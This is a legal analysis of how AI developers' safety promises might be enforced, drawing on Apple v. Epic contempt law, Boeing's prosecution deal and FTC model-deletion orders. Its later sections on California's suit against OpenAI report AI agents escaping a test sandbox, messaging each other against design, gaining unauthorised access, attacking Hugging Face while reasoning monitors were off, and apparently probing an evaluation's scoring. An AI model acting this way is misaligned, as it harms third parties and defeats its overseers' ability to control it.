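The finding on the commission depended on the meaning of "prohibit". One legal dictionary's definition includes "severely hinder", and the judges concluded that no rational developer would offer links at Apple's price. They compared Apple to Maryland, which two centuries earlier had tried to tax a national bank that it could not ban.

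The judges were willing to assume that the warning screen and two other restrictions complied with the injunction's literal terms. They still found Apple in contempt because it had designed the restrictions to defeat the injunction. Smith wrote that "parties may be held in contempt for violating the spirit of an injunction". A judge can therefore consider an order's purpose when a party relies on a doubtful literal reading, particularly one it chose to evade that purpose.

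The Ninth Circuit did not let Gonzalez Rogers use that purpose to justify every restriction she had imposed. It reversed the permanent ban on commissions because the ban gave Apple no way to purge its contempt, for example by proposing a reasonable fee. She could instead have banned commissions until she approved a fee. She had also ordered Apple to let developers in its discounted video and news programmes use the links, while accepting that excluding them did not itself break the injunction. The court told her to find a better justification for that part of her order or drop it.

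The strongest reason for considering an order's purpose comes from *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.*, a 1949 Supreme Court case. If courts could hold a party in contempt only for a plan that the order specifically banned, the party could devise a new plan each time a judge banned the last one and never face a sanction. Apple argues that *McComb* doesn't support a rule based on an order's spirit, because the order in that case expressly banned any practice that violated a particular statute.

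Apple objects more broadly that people need to know what an order forbids before a court punishes them for disobeying it. The risk of unfairness is greater in contempt because the judge who issued the order also decides whether someone broke it and what the consequences should be. Apple says Epic should have asked the court to change the injunction, which would have affected Apple's commission only from then on. That would have given Apple clear notice, but it would also have let Apple keep what it gained from its original plan, which ran for more than 15 months before the contempt ruling.

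It is also difficult to decide what an order's purpose is. The 2021 ruling was about customers' access to information, and the Ninth Circuit accepted that a commission does not by itself affect what customers can find out. It reasoned that this commission did, because at 27 percent it was so high that developers never added the links. That is persuasive, but it would be harder to say whether a 15 percent commission defeated the purpose, and a company charging that much could more plausibly claim a fair doubt.

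### The Supreme Court appeal

The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2026, and no judge called for a vote on rehearing it, according to IPWatchdog's *High Court Grants Cert in Apple’s Challenge to Ninth Circuit Contempt Ruling* (2026). On 30 June the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a party in civil contempt for violating an injunction's spirit when its text doesn't address the conduct.

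Apple told the justices that four other federal appeals courts find contempt only when a party has breached the clear text of an order. In one of its examples, a judge had blocked the Interior Department's temporary ban on offshore drilling, and the department immediately began work on a new ban with the same scope and substance. The judge found the department in contempt, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the injunction, as written, covered only the first ban. Apple has an interest in making the courts look divided, but the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that has criticised the Ninth Circuit's approach, also describes that court as alone in adopting it.

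Both companies now rely on the test from *Taggart*. Apple argues that courts have required "no fair ground of doubt" for more than 140 years, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*. Epic replies, in a brief quoted in Atkins (2026), *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, that there was no such doubt about Apple's conduct and that Apple's stricter standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole". The justices could therefore uphold the contempt finding without endorsing the Ninth Circuit's language about an injunction's spirit.

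They could also find contempt on some points but not others. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting neither side, and The News International's *Apple vs Epic* reports that the department backed at least part of Apple's argument but considered contempt justified for some link restrictions, including the plain buttons. On that view, Apple might escape contempt for the commission, because the order's text doesn't mention it, but would still be in contempt over the buttons, which the text mentions.

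The Supreme Court's docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) lists the argument for 11 January 2027, almost three years after Apple introduced the rules. In August 2026 Justice Elena Kagan refused Apple's request to pause the proceedings before Gonzalez Rogers, who still has to decide what commission, if any, Apple may charge.

### The invented commitment as a court order

If the invented developer settled a lawsuit and a federal judge turned its two original sentences into an injunction, some of that wording would support contempt, but much of it would leave room for fair doubt. The checkable version, with its 200-question test and its limit on how often testers could get past the filter, would leave less.

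| Wording of the order | What would prove a breach | Where fair doubt could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Test every new model | A record of a release, with no test for that model | Whether an altered model is "new" |
| Run the 200-question test on the exact version for release | Logs showing no test, a later test or a different version | Very little, if each version has a unique identifier |
| Withhold any model that crosses our threshold | A result the company itself recorded as above the threshold | What counts as crossing, if tests disagree or the order gives no score |
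| Withhold it until our filter works | Messages in which staff admit that the filter doesn't work | How often a working filter may fail |
| Withhold it until fewer than five of 1,000 attempts get past the filter | The outside testers' results | Whether a partly useful answer counts as getting past |

A release with no test would be the easiest violation to prove, because the testing team's files and the company's computer records would show whether the test ever ran. The developer could still claim that it had lost the results, unless the order required it to keep them, as the checkable version does.

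A token test would be harder to challenge. If the developer asked the model three easy questions, it could say it had run a test, just as Apple could say it had allowed links. The Ninth Circuit's approach would let a judge consider whether the developer had chosen those questions to defeat the order. A message telling staff to remove every question the model answered well would be strong evidence that it had. Under the rule Apple wants, that message might not matter, because the order required a test without saying what it had to contain.

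The developer would probably involve its lawyers in these discussions and claim that the messages were confidential legal advice. The Ninth Circuit held that Apple could not protect internal presentations that mainly concerned revenue merely because a court order had prompted them. By the same reasoning, a developer could have to disclose what was said in a meeting about how to release a model on schedule despite an injunction, although a lawyer's advice about what the order meant would normally stay private.

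Honest technical disagreement would be the developer's best defence. Suppose an order bans releasing any model "able to help a novice make a biological weapon". The state's expert runs a trial in which novices do better with the model, but the company's expert repeats it with harder tasks and finds no difference. The judge might think the state's expert is more likely to be right, but that would not meet the clear and convincing standard. A company that had relied on a competent study would also have a fair ground of doubt. If the order instead banned release *unless* a specified trial showed no meaningful help, that doubt would count against the developer, as it would have done under similar wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

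The order could also specify whose measurement counts. If it named an outside tester and barred release until that tester had signed a passing result, the judge would only need to check for the signature. The developer's scientists might still think, perhaps correctly, that the tester was wrong, but the developer would have to ask the judge to change the order before releasing the model.

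## Remedies once a breach is proven

Once a court or agency finds that a company broke a binding commitment, it has to choose a remedy. Civil penalties punish the company, and the money normally goes to the government. Damages compensate people for their losses, and restitution gives back money or property the company took from them. Disgorgement takes away the company's gains from the breach, even if nobody lost the same amount. An injunction controls the company's future conduct. An abatement order also controls future conduct but targets a continuing hazard, which the company may have to clean up or pay others to clean up. A monitorship places an outsider inside the company, often for years, to watch its conduct and report to the court or agency.

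Suppose a developer skipped a promised test of its model's biological weapons risks so that it could release the model two months early. A penalty would punish the developer, and disgorgement would take its profit from those two months, but neither would get the test done. A judge would need to issue an injunction to require the test, and a monitor could then check whether the developer took the test seriously.

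### Counting violations

Statutes often set a maximum penalty per violation, so the total depends on whether a court counts days, users, statements or something else. California's case against Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon shows how much the count matters. A trial judge found that the companies had misled doctors and patients about the health risks of surgical mesh implants. As Tushnet (2022), in *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, reports, the judge found 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, and imposed $1,250 for each:

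> (153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 = $343,993,750

The two statutes in California's pelvic mesh case against J&J each allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Opposes Review of $302 Million J&J Pelvic Mesh Fine*. The judge chose half that amount. If the judge had treated the whole campaign as one violation of each statute, the state could have collected at most $5,000.

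The state also had to prove each violation it counted. The judge had prepared a 23-page appendix explaining how each written or online marketing communication was likely to deceive, and the appeals court accepted those violations. But it removed about $42 million in penalties for sales visits, meals and health fairs, because the state had not shown what the sales staff said there. The judge had inferred it from their uniform training. The remaining $302 million became final when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

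An AI developer's safety claims are mostly in writing, so their content would be easy to prove. The number of violations would be harder to settle, because a false safety report read by a million people could count as one violation or a million. For an untested model left online for a year, SB 53's maximum penalty would be $1 million if the release counted as one violation and $365 million if each day counted separately.

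Counting violations by the number of users would tie the penalty to a model's popularity, which may have little to do with its danger. A chatbot with millions of users could lead to an enormous penalty, while a far more capable model used by only 50 employees would lead to a tiny one. Judges can partly correct for this by imposing less than the maximum per violation, but they can't exceed that maximum for the dangerous internal model.

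### Boeing's promise to prosecutors

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The system was linked to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. On the same day as the charge, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would postpone the case and drop it if Boeing kept a set of promises.

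Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to run a programme to prevent and detect fraud. It also paid $2.5 billion, according to MPR News' *DOJ says Boeing broke deal that avoided prosecution* (2024). The report describes the full amount as fines, but $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families, so only about a tenth was a penalty.

The agreement didn't provide for an independent monitor, and the department's own Fraud Section supervised the company. Victims' families asked Judge Reed O'Connor to add a monitor, but he refused in February 2023, as Compliance Week reported. He held that he had no authority to change the agreement's terms.

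The agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel covering an unused doorway blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by "failing to design, implement, and enforce" the promised programme throughout its operations. The finding concerned the programme, not the panel, but the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the blowout exposed Boeing's failure to keep its safety obligations.

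Boeing said it had honoured the agreement, but this made little legal difference because the agreement let the department alone decide whether there had been a breach. Prosecutors therefore avoided the kind of argument Apple could make over contempt.

The Justice Department, Boeing and the court struggled to agree on a remedy. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve three years' probation under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and signed a non-prosecution agreement. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a new fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the crash victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and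 quality programmes. Boeing would choose its own compliance consultant, who would report to the government and recommend improvements.

In November 2025, Judge O'Connor granted prosecutors' request to dismiss the charge against Boeing because the law gave him almost no power to refuse. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he wrote that Boeing's agreement with prosecutors "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". Prosecutors had argued that Boeing's compliance programme was improving and that a jury might acquit the company. O'Connor called the second argument "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession.

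Some families opposed the deal, but Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 supported it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The appeals court rejected the opposing families' challenge in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In May it refused to reconsider, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

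Nobody can say whether a monitor would have made Boeing comply, but the case shows that a strong legal position doesn't guarantee a strong remedy. The Justice Department had a signed confession and sole power to declare a breach, yet it settled for more money and another promise. A company's fear of prosecution depends on whether prosecutors seem willing to go to trial, and that can change after an election.

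The FAA had more success with the aircraft itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law halts dangerous systems, describes how the agency grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and lifted the ban in November 2020. Every aircraft needed a specified set of corrections before flying again. Boeing therefore had to fix a defined problem before its customers could use the planes, whereas the 2021 agreement let it continue doing business while it improved its compliance programme.

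### What a monitor adds

Unlike an auditor, a monitor stays to see whether the company fixes what went wrong. At the invented developer, a monitor could attend release meetings, watch staff run the biological weapons test and compare the result with the published report. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have invited might see much the same things, but a company can end that voluntary arrangement, which it can't lawfully do with a court-ordered monitor.

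A monitor's independence depends heavily on who appoints it. The Gujarat audit experiment supports O'Connor's concern about letting Boeing choose. Although few AI specialists are available, a court could still let the state pick the monitor and have the company pay through a fund it doesn't control.

### Orders to delete a model

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face recognition models. If the FTC had ordered the company to delete only the photos, it would have kept the technology it had built with them.

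The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) quotes Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, comparing it to taking back money earned through deceptive marketing. Her colleague Rohit Chopra called it an "important course correction". JOLT Digest reports that he contrasted it with a $170 million fine against Google and the $5 billion penalty against Facebook, which had left both companies with their models.

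An order to delete a model can deter a company that would treat a fine as a business expense. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during AI training, argues that a company caught using restricted data keeps the capability it gained if it must delete only the data. Breaking the law may then cost less than buying a licence. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) makes a similar point about the FTC's deletion orders, which threaten companies with the loss of a vital asset instead of a relatively small fine.

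The FTC relied mainly on Everalbum's own statement that it had deleted the models, which the company had to make in writing and under penalty of perjury. For 20 years or longer, the FTC could also demand records within ten days, interview staff who agreed to talk, and send investigators posing as customers. The order didn't require an outside expert to search the company's systems. It also let Everalbum keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, if its sworn statement described what it kept and why.

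Perez points out that an outsider can't easily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because the company can quickly copy it and train the copy further until it is hard to recognise. An executive who lies about the deletion under oath faces a serious risk of a perjury charge, but that threat gives less protection when the executive doesn't know that an engineer kept a backup.

A later order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid combined deletion with a ban on use. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images it had collected for its face recognition system and any models derived from them, and it couldn't use face recognition in its shops for five years. The ban helps if a forgotten copy of a model survives, because running it in a shop would itself be a breach.

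A company may instead ask to keep its model and remove only what the model learned from the unlawful data, a process called unlearning. To check the result, an enforcer might compare the model's behaviour on the deleted records with its behaviour on records it had supposedly never seen. If the test can't distinguish the two groups, it scores about 0.5, which people often take as proof that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

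Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models they had retrained without the disputed records, so the correct score was known. The test gave scores close to 0.5 on research papers but as low as 0.122 on books, so a company that had fully complied would have wrongly failed. In one of the book experiments, choosing comparison records from the same source as the deleted ones raised the score from 0.257 to 0.523.

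Gulati and Wunder then tried three unlearning methods that use less compute, in a setting where the test worked. No version removed the traces of the deleted records while leaving the rest of the model largely intact. Their models were tiny by frontier standards, and the experiments covered only data added after the main training, so a better method might succeed elsewhere. An auditor using their approach would need copies of the model from before and after the deletion, plus retrained versions for comparison. Retraining a frontier model even once could be extremely expensive.

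### Three AI breaches

How useful each remedy is depends on what the developer did and who now has the model.

| Remedy | Skipped test, no harm | Released model that the developer can withdraw | Copied weights that nobody can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Punishes the breach without proof of harm | Encourages quick withdrawal if each day counts | Punishes the developer but leaves the copies in use |
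| Damages or restitution | Little or nothing to repay | Covers losses that victims can trace to the model | Losses may continue for years and exceed what the developer can pay |
| Disgorgement | Takes the profit from an early release, if a court can calculate it | Takes the profit up to withdrawal | Takes little if the developer gave the weights away or lost them to a thief |
| Injunction or abatement order | Requires the missing test and records of later ones | Keeps the model offline until it passes | Stops the developer sharing more copies and can make it help limit the harm |
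| Model deletion | Excessive, unless a late test reveals serious danger | Prevents a later release, if someone can verify it | Destroys only the developer's copies |
| Monitorship | Checks that staff run later tests properly | Checks that staff aren't still using the model | Helps protect the next model's weights |

An injunction ordering the skipped test would probably achieve the most, since the developer could still run it on a stored copy of the model. A penalty would also discourage the developer from skipping the next one. Deletion makes less sense here than it did for Everalbum, whose models were built partly from unlawfully used photos, because the model in this example would have had the same abilities if the developer had tested it on time. Skipping the test allowed an earlier release, so a court should aim disgorgement at the extra revenue from that. A monitor would be a heavy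 response to one missed test, but a reasonable one if the developer had missed several.

A developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on servers the developer controls. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July, after training a filter to block the safeguard bypass that the government had cited.

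The government acted under export controls and had not proved a breach. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known. Still, the episode shows that a developer can take a major model offline and restore it after a specific fix. A judge could set similar conditions for the invented developer, but withdrawal would also cut off customers who used the model for harmless work.

Copied weights are much harder to deal with, because an injunction against the developer doesn't bind a stranger who downloaded them. A court might be able to order a hosting platform to remove the files. Perez describes a similar approach in Europe, where search engines must sometimes remove links from searches for a person's name even though the original page stays online. Removal would make the weights harder to find, but people could still share them privately or alter them so that platforms didn't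 recognise them. If the developer had released the model under a licence it couldn't withdraw, its legal position would be unclear. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) notes that nobody knew how the FTC would treat a company that had openly released a model it was later told to delete.

Ordering the developer to delete its own copy of the model could make matters worse. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use it to find and help fix them before attackers exploit them. A judge might do better to order the developer to pay for that work and to keep the model on a secure system until the work is finished.

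## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the company it controls in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is the first large test of whether a state can hold a frontier developer to its safety promises after something has gone wrong. It concerns internal tests that OpenAI ran on experimental models without needing outside approval. Some of the facts are admitted, but no court has decided whether they amount to a breach.

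### From the tests to the lawsuit

In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop a model from affecting anything outside them.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure that ability accurately. The checkable version of the invented commitment also requires switching off the filters, for the same reason. But with the filters off, safety depended much more on the sandbox and on whoever was watching it.

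OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the attack. Not For Private Gain, the group that criticised the company's restructuring, reviewed the public record in September and reported that agents OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. It also reported that a team noticed this that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

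Over a weekend that month, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible and announced this on 21 July.

Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. His office then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October, and Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates it to September. Both may be right, because the complaint refers to "subpoenas" in the plural. The lawsuit came about two months after his office announced the investigation,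 which is quick for a case this technical.

### Where the evidence came from

Hugging Face, the victim, exposed the attack. No regulator, auditor or whistleblower had warned the public about it, and SB 53's reporting system played no visible part. As a technology company, Hugging Face had staff who could recognise an intrusion and stop it. A small hospital or local council might have taken far longer to notice, and might never have identified who was responsible.

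OpenAI then supplied much of the evidence. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged in its August technical report that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. It is more independent than OpenAI's report, although it relies partly on records OpenAI had assembled.

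The complaint says that OpenAI, under investigation by the state, "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had disclosed publicly, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

It is unclear how serious most of these incidents were. Bonta told reporters that they involved "loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to CNBC coverage reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that they are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent opening a forbidden web page might count as one incident, and so might the attack on Hugging Face. The total also depends on how carefully OpenAI searched its logs, since a developer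 that searched less carefully would have fewer incidents to report.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into software databases and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and that they gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that the models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, the month before the attack on Hugging Face.

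| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
| The monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations | OpenAI admits it |
| About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part | METR and Redwood reported this after an investigation at OpenAI |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says OpenAI admitted it to investigators |
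| OpenAI could have foreseen the attack | The state alleges it |
| OpenAI misled the public about its testing | The state alleges it |
| OpenAI withheld information from investigators | The state alleges it, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| OpenAI broke California law | The state alleges it, and no court has ruled |

### Deception and unfair practices

The first of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law. Part of that claim concerns deception, and that part depends on what OpenAI promised. The complaint's introduction only paraphrases the company's assurances, so a judge will need to see OpenAI's own statements and their dates. If the company wrote that it monitored every test, its admission that the monitors didn't run on this evaluation would be strong evidence that the statement was false, but a statement that it "invests heavily in monitoring" could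 still be true.

The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. An unpublished policy can be evidence that OpenAI knew, when it made its public statements, what precautions it should have taken, even though the policy can't mislead anyone by itself.

As part of this claim, the state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state can argue this without showing that OpenAI broke a promise, but it has to explain why the company is responsible for what the agents did. OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reports. Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws.

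The state's best evidence comes from the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation and let it continue, and one employee, quoted by Not For Private Gain, admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI could reply that these signs look clearer in hindsight. Some support for that reply comes from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But he was describing how it looked to the victim, and OpenAI knew much more than he did about its agents' recent behaviour.

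OpenAI has some basis for objecting that the state has singled it out. According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The other incidents don't excuse OpenAI, and might even have made the attack easier to foresee. But if careful competitors had similar failures, OpenAI could argue that it took the precautions a reasonable developer would have taken.

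### Public nuisance

The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which under California law is something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. This claim doesn't depend on any promise, so the state could win it by proving that the testing endangered the public, even if the deception claim failed because OpenAI's statements were too vague.

California has used nuisance law before to make former manufacturers of lead paint pay towards removing hazards from old homes. That hazard was in particular buildings, and people could inspect it. The danger in OpenAI's case is that another group of agents might escape and attack something more important than a hosting platform. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint raises the possibility of interference with power grids, hospital systems and financial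 institutions. The state will have to persuade a judge that this risk is large enough and likely to continue.

The state also argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, IBTimes UK reports. Testing whether a model can hack is valuable because a developer that never ran the test could release a dangerous model without knowing it. But the state's argument is much stronger if the same test could have been run with better isolation and working monitors, since the public would then get the benefit without the danger.

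### Why the incident fell outside SB 53's reporting duty

KQED reported in July that California's AI law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. By KQED's reading, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading leaves out the one category of incident that could still apply, in which a model deceives its developer. The exclusion is part of this category and covers only tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. It would still have to prove that the model deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

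A report would have told the public little anyway, because the state keeps such reports confidential. KQED asked how often frontier models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. The complaint gives that number for one company. Investigators obtained it, but apparently it had not been submitted through the reporting system. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that his work on it wasn't finished.

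A breach of SB 53's other duties could still support the state's first claim, but Bonta had good reasons to choose the broader Unfair Competition Law. Under SB 53, he would have to connect OpenAI's conduct to a catastrophic risk or to the wording of OpenAI's framework, which covers only some models used inside the company. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can rely on assurances in blog posts and safety reports about risks of any size.

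### The argument over withheld information

In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation and refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

OpenAI describes its conduct very differently. In October its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company would give the attorney general's office information about the Hugging Face incident and how OpenAI had responded. After California sued, he told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

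Both accounts may be accurate, because OpenAI has published a great deal about one attack, whereas the state says it wants details of more than 80 incidents. A company might reasonably hesitate to hand over descriptions of security flaws it hasn't fixed, or to name other victims without asking them. It might also hold back documents because it expects a lawsuit. Nobody can tell which explanation fits without comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI sent.

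The regular meetings required by OpenAI's 2025 agreement give Bonta another source of information. Not For Private Gain reports that nothing about these meetings is public. If OpenAI discussed its losses of control there, the accusation of stonewalling would look weaker. If its executives attended a meeting after the agents had started escaping and didn't mention what they knew, the state might have grounds to say OpenAI broke its promise in the agreement to provide timely information.

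The lawsuit should make it harder for either side to avoid the question. The state can now demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can rule on objections and penalise a refusal to comply. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times. An employee who knows which incidents OpenAI left out could save investigators months of work.

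### Whether OpenAI kept its 2025 agreements

Not For Private Gain's September review lists 20 commitments that OpenAI made to California and Delaware when it restructured. Lawyers at two organisations that campaign on AI safety wrote the review. The group is an interested critic, but it is willing to credit OpenAI where the evidence supports doing so.

| Rating in the review | Number of commitments | Example |
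|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | OpenAI keeps its headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet regularly with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions |
| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors sit on three board committees |
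| To be determined | 2 | OpenAI publishes an annual report on its mission |

Eight of the commitments are only "presumed" compliant, because the reviewers found no public sign of a breach. For example, they couldn't see the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, so they couldn't confirm that the right remains in place. The commitments they could check most easily, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters, have little to do with whether its models are safe.

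The best evidence about the committee comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that it had met no pushback. This sworn testimony counts against the worry that the committee approves whatever the company wants. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

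His testimony also concerned releases, while the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier failures or took part in the decision to resume testing on 7 July. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The reviewers therefore rate OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with its promise to provide the nonprofit with enough staff and resources.

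At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The reviewers think this shows that OpenAI has lost sight of the nonprofit's supervisory role. Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that the company does the technical work.

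It is harder to build a case on the reviewers' doubts about whether directors followed the rule to consider only the mission. The reviewers infer a possible breach from the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, but directors who cared only about the mission could still have misjudged a risk or never heard about it. The reviewers also don't identify any safety decision that directors made for financial reasons.

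Two commitments had deadlines that an outsider could check. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and its first annual mission report was due at about the same time. As of September it had done neither, and the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards. The reviewers want the report to explain what the committee knew about the incidents before the attack and what it did about them. The agreements require the report to demonstrate progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could probably publish one that left that information out.

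### Other investigations

Other states responded publicly before California did. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states, not including California, wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including notes that its agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves, and warned that a court could penalise it for losing evidence. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

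A demand to keep records is useful because almost all the evidence is on OpenAI's computers, and routine operations could erase some of it. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt the server that its agents had crashed, it wiped the messages they had left there.

The letter also told OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. This might prevent another attack, but it would also stop OpenAI from finding out how dangerous its newest models were. A developer that had promised to run such tests before each release would have to delay the release or break its promise. A narrower demand, such as running monitors throughout every test, would have avoided most of this conflict.

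The letter relied on early reports and said the agents had intended to steal an answer key. Later that month, METR concluded from its investigation that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scoring worked. The difference probably matters little to Hugging Face, but it shows that the first accounts were provisional.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly caused its users, according to the Associated Press, but those cases concern a product on sale rather than internal testing.

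### What California wants from the court

Some reports, including Barmann's, say the state is seeking monetary damages. The complaint's caption doesn't list damages, but IBTimes UK reports that the state is seeking restitution and OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover the cost of the attack.

The civil penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be:

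> 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted every person who read a misleading statement, a million readers would bring the maximum to $5 billion. The profits would also be hard to calculate, because OpenAI didn't sell the evaluation to anyone. The state would have to show that careless testing helped the company release products sooner or more cheaply, and then estimate how much money that advantage was worth.

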